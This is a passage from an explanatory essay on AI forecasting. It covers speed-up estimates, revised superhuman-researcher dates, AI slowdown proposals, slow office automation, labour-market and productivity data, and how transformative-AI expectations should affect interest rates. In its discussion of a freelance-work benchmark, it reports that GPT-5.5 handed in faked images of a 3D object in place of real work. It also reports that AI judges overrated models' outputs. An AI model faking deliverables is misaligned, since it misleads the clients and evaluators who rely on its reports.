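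The two comparisons also draw on different evidence. The grading covers the whole industry and relies mostly on public figures, while the five-month lead comes from one company's unreleased models. OpenAI's published index scores show no similar doubling. *AI 2027* also gives its speed-ups for research on algorithms, whereas METR's estimate covers all progress, so comparing them requires assumptions about how much algorithms contribute to overall progress.

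The lead also depends on METR's central estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI still caused 80% of that increase, progress without AI would be 1.06 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.2, and the five-month lead would probably disappear. At the other end of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast, the factor would be about 2.1.

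AI's contribution to research had the story's worst score in February but was ahead of schedule in November. It may have grown that quickly, or the team's earlier estimates may have been too low. Readers can't tell how much of the change each explanation accounts for, because Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence.

The team's own model hadn't anticipated it either. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several ways of working out a new date for the SAR:

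| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in what staff report about their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

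The earliest date is the least convincing. To get it, the team ran the AI Futures Model many times and kept only the simulations that reached a speed-up of about 1.7 by November 2026. The model gave such a speed-up a very low probability, so the remaining simulations are unusual. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

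The simpler methods give dates about a year apart, and several of them depend on Anthropic's data. If the company's recent progress was partly a temporary burst, those methods' dates would all be too early. But most of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. The team gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

### Todd's scoring of other forecasters

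*AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress, so events can fall behind it and still run ahead of nearly everyone else's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Todd compared about 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it by less.

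| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
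| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. His forecast of six-hour time horizons by the end of 2026 seemed on track, while his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

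The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. A mathematics institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

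Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark charts. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so high scores can come sooner than low ones suggest.

Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well. *AI 2027* was also among the most accurate forecasts. Its forecast for the largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 was $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

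AI has progressed quickly on benchmarks, but office work has so far changed slowly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Most of the big forecasting misses were in mathematics and programming, the subjects in which AI companies can train models most easily.

### Who now expects 2027

Several well-known forecasters and researchers shortened their timelines in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about such risks still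 think they are more likely to come in a few years than in a few months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been more sceptical, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. The new forecast doesn't commit him to 2027.

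On 25 November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, Digg reported. Legg has used the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. This is an easier standard than TED-AI, which must match top experts at almost everything, so Legg's 65% and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% may reflect similar views of how fast AI is improving.

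Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought some people had overreacted. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that much of the November revision was overdue, because the companies had been describing their faster progress for months, and that a report largely confirming it shouldn't have moved anyone's forecast by years.

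That criticism is hard to dismiss in Lifland's case, since his median for the SAR moved by about three years. A forecaster who had already given the companies' accounts some weight would have moved less. But METR had seen private records and found a faster pace than Anthropic's public report described, so its study also gave forecasters new evidence. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also advised people to prepare for the possibility that life will still be mostly normal in 2029. Others, such as Ege Erdil, still expect a much longer wait.

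### What deliberate delays would change

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and that assumption has become less realistic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

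Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, under which pretraining would have started in November instead of January. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

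A six-week delay in training can delay the arrival of advanced AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when training starts, the company can use better methods than it would have had in November.

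A waiting period does more, because it keeps a company from using its newest model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

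All of these delays are short compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. Even the longest would only move an SAR due in September 2027 to later that year. A long pause in AI research, which Lifland favours, could make the dates wrong by years even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

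## Why office work may be automated more slowly than AI improves

AI has beaten most forecasts of what it would be able to do by now, but offices have changed much less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, a drop of roughly 2%. The gap between what AI can do and what employers use it for could last for decades, or close soon after AI can do whole jobs instead of parts of them.

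### What company leaders predicted

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the warning about entry-level jobs with the same window, but wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. So even Amodei expected jobs to change more slowly than AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and other people do at a computer.

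The deadline for Suleyman's prediction is August 2027 and the deadline for Amodei's first prediction is May 2030, so neither has failed yet. The economy would have to change very quickly for them to come true. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026). The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean another ten million out of work.

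Amodei had also predicted, in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that was unusually keen on AI. The share of code changes the company labelled as AI-written reached about 90% by April 2026, roughly 13 months after Amodei's prediction. The company still had work for people, though. Its total code changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 while the number per active developer grew 2.1-fold, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. Some of them were managers who had rarely written code before.

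### How small errors add up

Long jobs are hard for AI partly because one bad step can spoil the result. If a job has *n* steps that must all go right, and an AI independently gets each one right with probability *p*, it finishes the job correctly with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
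| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail most 100-step jobs. At 99.9%, it could do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Employers also usually want AI to succeed much more than half the time. In this simple model, the longest job an AI can finish 99% of the time is 69 times shorter than the longest job it can finish half the time, since ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 = 69. An AI with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Closing that gap would take about six doublings, or two years if horizons double every four months. Compounding errors therefore give good reason to expect a delay of a few years, but not of several decades.

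The model also underestimates the chance of success when an AI can fix its own mistakes. If the AI catches and fixes nine out of ten, a success rate of 99% per step becomes 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Longer programming tasks are usually harder for AI, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that this pattern didn't hold in a test on freelance projects.

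### Checking, unwritten knowledge and the step that stays human

AI can only fix mistakes it notices. In programming, automatic tests catch many errors, but nobody can write such a test for a marketing plan or a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety, a research group that helped create the freelance test, tried using AI to judge the finished projects. The AI judges overrated the work of two models, GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In a 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 handed in faked images of the object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. If an employer needs an expert to check work this carefully, AI may save little of the expert's time.

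A lot of what workers know is also tacit, meaning they have never written it down and might struggle to explain it. An accountant may know which client always sends the wrong spreadsheet, and a programmer may know why a ten-year-old system treats one customer differently. A study of developers at the company found a pattern that fits this. When they started using AI, their output rose by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

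As in AI research, a small amount of remaining human work can limit a whole job. Someone who still has to do eight hours of a 40-hour week by hand can produce at most five times as much. Economists call this a weak link, and its importance depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage of making software. If both inputs matter equally, output is then

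Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of AI-assisted work, H is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no further increase in A can add more than a fraction of a percentage point. The equal weights are invented, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind.

A weak link limits how much a company can produce, but it doesn't necessarily protect jobs. If customers buy no more than before, a worker who becomes five times as productive can do the work of five, so the company no longer needs the other four. The weak-link argument implies slow job losses only if a lot of human work remains or if demand grows as output gets cheaper.

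### Liability and the time it takes to reorganise

Someone has to pay when work goes wrong. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. That mistake cost the airline about C$800, but errors in medicine, law or accounting can cost far more.

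Suppose AI saves a company $40 on each case but gets 5 more cases in every 1,000 wrong than a person would, and each mistake costs $10,000. The extra mistakes cost an average of $50 per case, so the company loses $10 per case by using AI. If improvements cut the difference to 1 in 1,000, that cost falls to $10 and the company gains $30 per case. Liability can therefore hold back adoption for years and then quite suddenly stop being an obstacle.

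Companies also have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. In testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) used the example of electricity. In older factories, large central engines drove all the machinery through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but manufacturers had to be willing to redesign the building and the work inside it. Many American companies are at an early stage of this process with AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

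### *AI as Normal Technology* and Erdil's 2040

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine several of these limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but took decades to spread. Their argument doesn't depend on AI research stalling, because the delays they describe come after a technology is invented.

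Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of AI failing where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. They also give little weight to AI's high scores on the bar exam, because lawyers' work is different from answering exam questions. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more of people's work to be deciding what it should do and supervising it.

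In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of the AI 2027 team to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI would probably reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon but might still fail at mundane tasks that people find easy. They mainly disagree about whether AI that can do nearly everything is a few years away. Since both groups expect AI to have fairly ordinary effects before such AI exists, slow change in offices today is only weak evidence for either side's view.

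Ege Erdil's forecast falls between the two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Many office jobs could disappear years before full automation.

Erdil's doubts are more about what AI will be able to do than how quickly companies will adopt it. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, he argued that AI had gained each major new ability, such as using language or reasoning, only after training compute grew roughly a thousandfold. He thought AI still lacked several abilities that whole jobs require, and that compute couldn't keep growing so fast for long. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan maintains that algorithms have contributed most of the recent progress. If he's right, slower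 growth in compute would matter less than Erdil's argument implies, though it would still hold back experiments.

### If AI can do the whole job

Most of these limits arise from combining AI with people. An AI that could do a whole job would not have to wait for a person to finish a step. It could pick up unwritten knowledge as a new employee does, by reading old messages, asking colleagues and making mistakes. The company could then copy what it had learned instead of training each new hire. The comparison with electricity would also be weaker, because factories needed a new layout when a motor couldn't take over a worker's job, whereas an AI worker could use the same email, software and meetings as the person it replaced. Where established companies were slow to change, new ones with few employees could undercut them.

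The company that He and colleagues studied is a small-scale example of how quickly a limit on human reviewing capacity can disappear. As AI wrote more code, each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and in less than a year the company gave more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

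Some obstacles would remain even with very capable AI. Laws can require a licensed person to approve a decision, and some customers will pay to deal with a person. The pace of automation also depends on how long AI can do most of a job but not all of it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI was improving gradually at many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. This suggests workers will get some warning. But gradual progress on single tasks can still produce a sudden change in employment, because an employer can't remove a job until AI can do the last essential part of it.

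### Tests on paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects that clients paid freelancers to do, so it comes closer to real jobs than most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

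| Date | Best AI | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch article on the ranking of 10 November. Four doublings in just over a year is very fast. The Center for AI Safety puts the doubling time at three months and thinks AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But a percentage can't keep doubling for long, and the best model still failed on 58.7% of the projects. The result also depends heavily on one model, since the second-best completed only 21.3%.

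Some of the improvement up to July came from how the testers used the models. They added a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction, according to 新智元. They also let Fable 5 spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $930, more than the $600 that clients paid on average. At the same budget, a success rate of 41.3% would lower the cost to about $360, not including the cost of paying someone to check which projects are acceptable.

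The July score also covers only 218 of the 240 projects because, The Decoder reports, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the testers could evaluate the rest. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, well above any other model's.

The index excludes physical work, conversations with clients and assignments that last for months, so doing 41% of its projects doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in several tests of this kind are clearly defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a digital job from start to finish.

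Epoch AI therefore tested AI on work closer to a real job. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) later covered a wider set of the organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and required models to find the relevant context themselves. The best models met 65% of Epoch's standards for its staff. This is further from automation than it sounds, because a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still need a person to finish it.

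These tests measure ability under conditions the testers chose, and none can show whether anyone has lost work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, looks at demand instead. It found that clients wanted a changing mix of work as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with a period in which AI changes freelance work without eliminating it.

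### More code, but few more releases

Programming is the best place to look for large effects, because AI is especially good at it and companies record what programmers do. In June 2025, the technology chief at the company studied by He and colleagues told staff to use AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. They met the target in ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Announcing the target had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising over the following months.

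He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. They compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by tracking developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The company didn't choose at random who would use AI, and early adopters may have changed other habits at the same time. The average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The study is strong evidence that AI increased the amount of code, but the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most companies would probably gain less.

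It also can't show how useful the extra code was. Demirer and colleagues tracked output through later stages, closer to its release to customers, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The table shows how much each measure grew after developers adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
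|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

A weak link would produce this result. AI writes code very quickly, but people still decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would not show.

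Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users may be using AI privately. Anything else that changed over that year could therefore look like an effect of AI. They found no difference in trends before adoption and, as a further check, ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. Both steps make it more plausible that AI caused the differences, but they can't replace a randomised trial. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

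Customers seem to have gained even less. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. AI that is better at programming won't solve the problem if the main difficulty is finding customers.

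### The missing white-collar jobs

The clearest sign of trouble in employment is a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the non-profit RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million they estimated it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment fell after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They found that the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

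The size of the gap depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than estimated after 2019 even without AI, the expected number in 2026 would be about 1.1 million lower, and three quarters of the gap would disappear. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports their caution, since white-collar employment began falling in spring 2023, months after ChatGPT's release and long before AI agents could do much office work. The estimate shows that something unusual happened to these jobs, but not how much of it AI caused.

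Their figures on entry-level work are closer to Amodei's prediction. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level positions was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it barely changed. This comparison rules out causes that affect all industries equally, but interest rates may affect industries such as technology and finance more than others. Even if AI caused the entire drop, that would be far from eliminating half of entry-level jobs.

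RAISE US isn't neutral about AI. It exists to help workers adapt to the technology, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). That's no reason to reject its numbers, but other researchers have found smaller effects. Carollo and colleagues concluded, mostly from evidence available in June, that AI had affected some young workers and a few narrow occupations, but that its overall effect on employment was small and mixed.

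*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people ask Claude to do to identify the occupations that use AI most, and compared them with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the high-use group after 2023, but the study found no effect on employment. The largest declines were among service workers and low-paid workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. That pattern is strange if AI mainly threatens well-paid office work, and it could partly reflect the end of the unusually rapid wage growth that low-paid Americans had after the pandemic.

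Layoff announcements are a poor guide too. Companies cited AI in about 121,400 announced job cuts in 2026 by November, up from 54,800 in all of 2025, Mint reports. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, while others avoid mentioning it. Employers can also shrink without dismissing anyone. About 2.1% of American workers quit each month, so an average employer that stopped replacing people who quit would lose 22% of its staff in a year. The bank Wells Fargo had about 8% fewer employees in its third quarter than a year earlier, after its chief executive promised to rely on people leaving. AI could reduce office employment considerably in this way before unemployment rose much among experienced workers, and people looking for their first job would suffer most.

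### Productivity in the whole economy

If AI were already doing a large share of office work, the economy should be producing more per hour. American productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, according to a paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Over ten years, the faster rate would make the country 7% richer per person than the slower one. That gain is substantial, but productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004. Syverson thinks that the longer the current growth lasts, the more plausible AI becomes as a cause.

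Many things besides AI could account for an increase of this size. Suppose AI helped white-collar workers, who hold about a fifth of American jobs, produce 10% more over three years. If they contribute to the economy in proportion to their numbers, overall productivity would grow about 0.7 percentage points a year faster, which equals the whole observed rise. So AI could already have had a useful effect, or none, and national totals alone can't show which.

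Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise began before generative AI spread. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the think tank CSIS argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that output per worker has grown well, but total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses all its inputs, has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. Companies may be getting more from each worker partly by buying more equipment. The same thing happened early in the internet boom of the 1990s, so weak figures now don't rule out larger gains later.

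Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, finds signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. His simulation measures the effects of spending and rising wealth but leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, so it can't show how large those gains are.

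The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson believes AI's productivity gains have begun, Ma reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026). He says productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies first spend time and money on training staff and changing how they work, which adds little to measured output, and benefit later. This would explain weak figures in the early years, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because slow growth can always mean that the benefits are still to come. Official statistics may also miss some gains. RAND points out that GDP mostly ignores the value of free digital services, including chatbots, and can understate improvements in quality.

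A recession could speed up the automation of office work. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that Furman, in a discussion on 12 November, feared that companies which cut staff in a downturn would use AI instead of rehiring when business recovered. Office employment could then fall sharply within a year or two, even if AI had been improving steadily and companies had adopted it slowly until then.

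## What short timelines should do to interest rates

Employment and productivity figures measure only what AI has already done to the economy. Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could move years earlier. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and were still revising it in June 2026. They count AI as transformative only if it pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

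### Why savers would want more interest

Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend the same next year. If they are patient and sure to be alive then, they lose nothing by lending out $1 for a year, so they would do it without interest.

Now suppose they expect a boom that will let them spend $100,000 next year. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, so this person would want $2 next year in return for $1 now, which is an interest rate of 100%. Suppose instead that their income will stay the same, but there is a 50% chance that AI will have killed everyone by then. They would have only a 50% chance of being alive to spend the repayment, so they would again want $2.

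If most people reason like this, many will try to borrow or save less, and few will want to lend. They can't all spend more this year, because the economy can produce only a limited amount. Interest rates therefore rise until enough people are willing to lend. Expecting either a boom or a catastrophe pushes rates up, whereas the two would push share prices in different directions.

### The formula for the real rate

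Economists write the saver's choice as an equation:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × β × s × E[u′(C₁)]

The left side is the value of spending one more dollar now. The right side is the value of lending it at a real interest rate of r and spending the repayment next year. β is slightly below 1 for an impatient person, s is the chance of surviving the year, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The two sides are equal under the person's best plan, because they would save less if the left side were larger and more if the right side were larger.

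Suppose that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to C^(−γ) as spending C rises, and that the possible growth rates follow a bell curve. The equation then becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v.

- ρ is impatience. At 1%, people value a pleasure next year about 1% less than the same pleasure now.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth in what people consume.
- γ is risk aversion, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If they become twice as rich, the dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.
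- v is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected. Extinction risk enters the formula directly, so a risk of 5% a year adds five percentage points to the rate.

The final term lowers the rate because people who are unsure of the future save more in case it turns out badly. It is usually tiny. If growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year and γ is 2, the term subtracts less than a tenth of a point. But AI could make the future much less certain. Suppose it raises expected growth from 2% to 5% and makes growth typically vary by 20 points. The higher growth adds six points to the real rate and the uncertainty subtracts about eight, so the rate falls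 from 4.9% to 3%. Chow and colleagues accept that a sufficiently risky boom could lower rates. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a 2026 model in which people save heavily because they don't know whether a boom will come, and interest rates rise only moderately.

### From a probability to a yield

AI forecasts usually give the chance of some event by a certain year, and a simpler calculation turns such a chance into a yield. Suppose investors come to believe that there is a probability p that money will be nearly worthless to them in year T, because they will be either dead or so rich that another dollar makes no difference. A bond that pays $1 in year T is then useful to them only if neither happens, so its price falls to (1 − p) times what it was. Its annual yield rises by about

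−ln(1 − p) / T.

A 30% chance within ten years therefore adds 0.357 ÷ 10, or about 3.6 percentage points a year. This illustrates the simple model and assumes that nothing else about the future changes.

| Chance that money is worthless by the time the bond pays | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 20-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
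| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 8.0 points | 5.4 points |

The calculation also works backwards, from yield to probability. If AI has added x to the yield on a T-year bond, the implied probability is 1 − e^(−xT). One extra percentage point implies a probability of about 10% on a ten-year bond and 26% on a 30-year bond.

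It is hard to know how much of a yield is due to AI. Many estimates of the normal long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) calls the rise a puzzle. Someone who wrongly attributed a rise of that size to AI would infer from 30-year bonds a 26% probability of transformative AI when the true probability was zero. Low yields are therefore better evidence against a high probability of transformative AI than slightly raised yields are for a small one.

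The result also depends on how AI affects people's incomes. In the next table, each outcome has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and γ is 2.

| Outcome | Value of an extra dollar, compared with no AI | Change in the 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Nothing | +1.1 points |
| Everyone is ten times richer | One hundredth | +1.0 points |
| Everyone is twice as rich | One quarter | +0.8 points |
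| Everyone is half as rich | Four times | −2.6 points |

The prospect of a disaster that leaves people alive but poor lowers yields, because the survivors would badly need their savings. Chow and colleagues distinguish this case from extinction, and their claim about catastrophe covers only extinction. An investor who fears both extinction and a ruinous war fought with AI could reasonably accept a lower yield than one who fears neither.

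*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a way to check part of this. If the only change is that investors think money is more likely to become worthless, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same date should fall in price by the same percentage. If one moves more than the other, investors must also have changed their minds about something else, such as inflation.

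### Growth and real rates across countries

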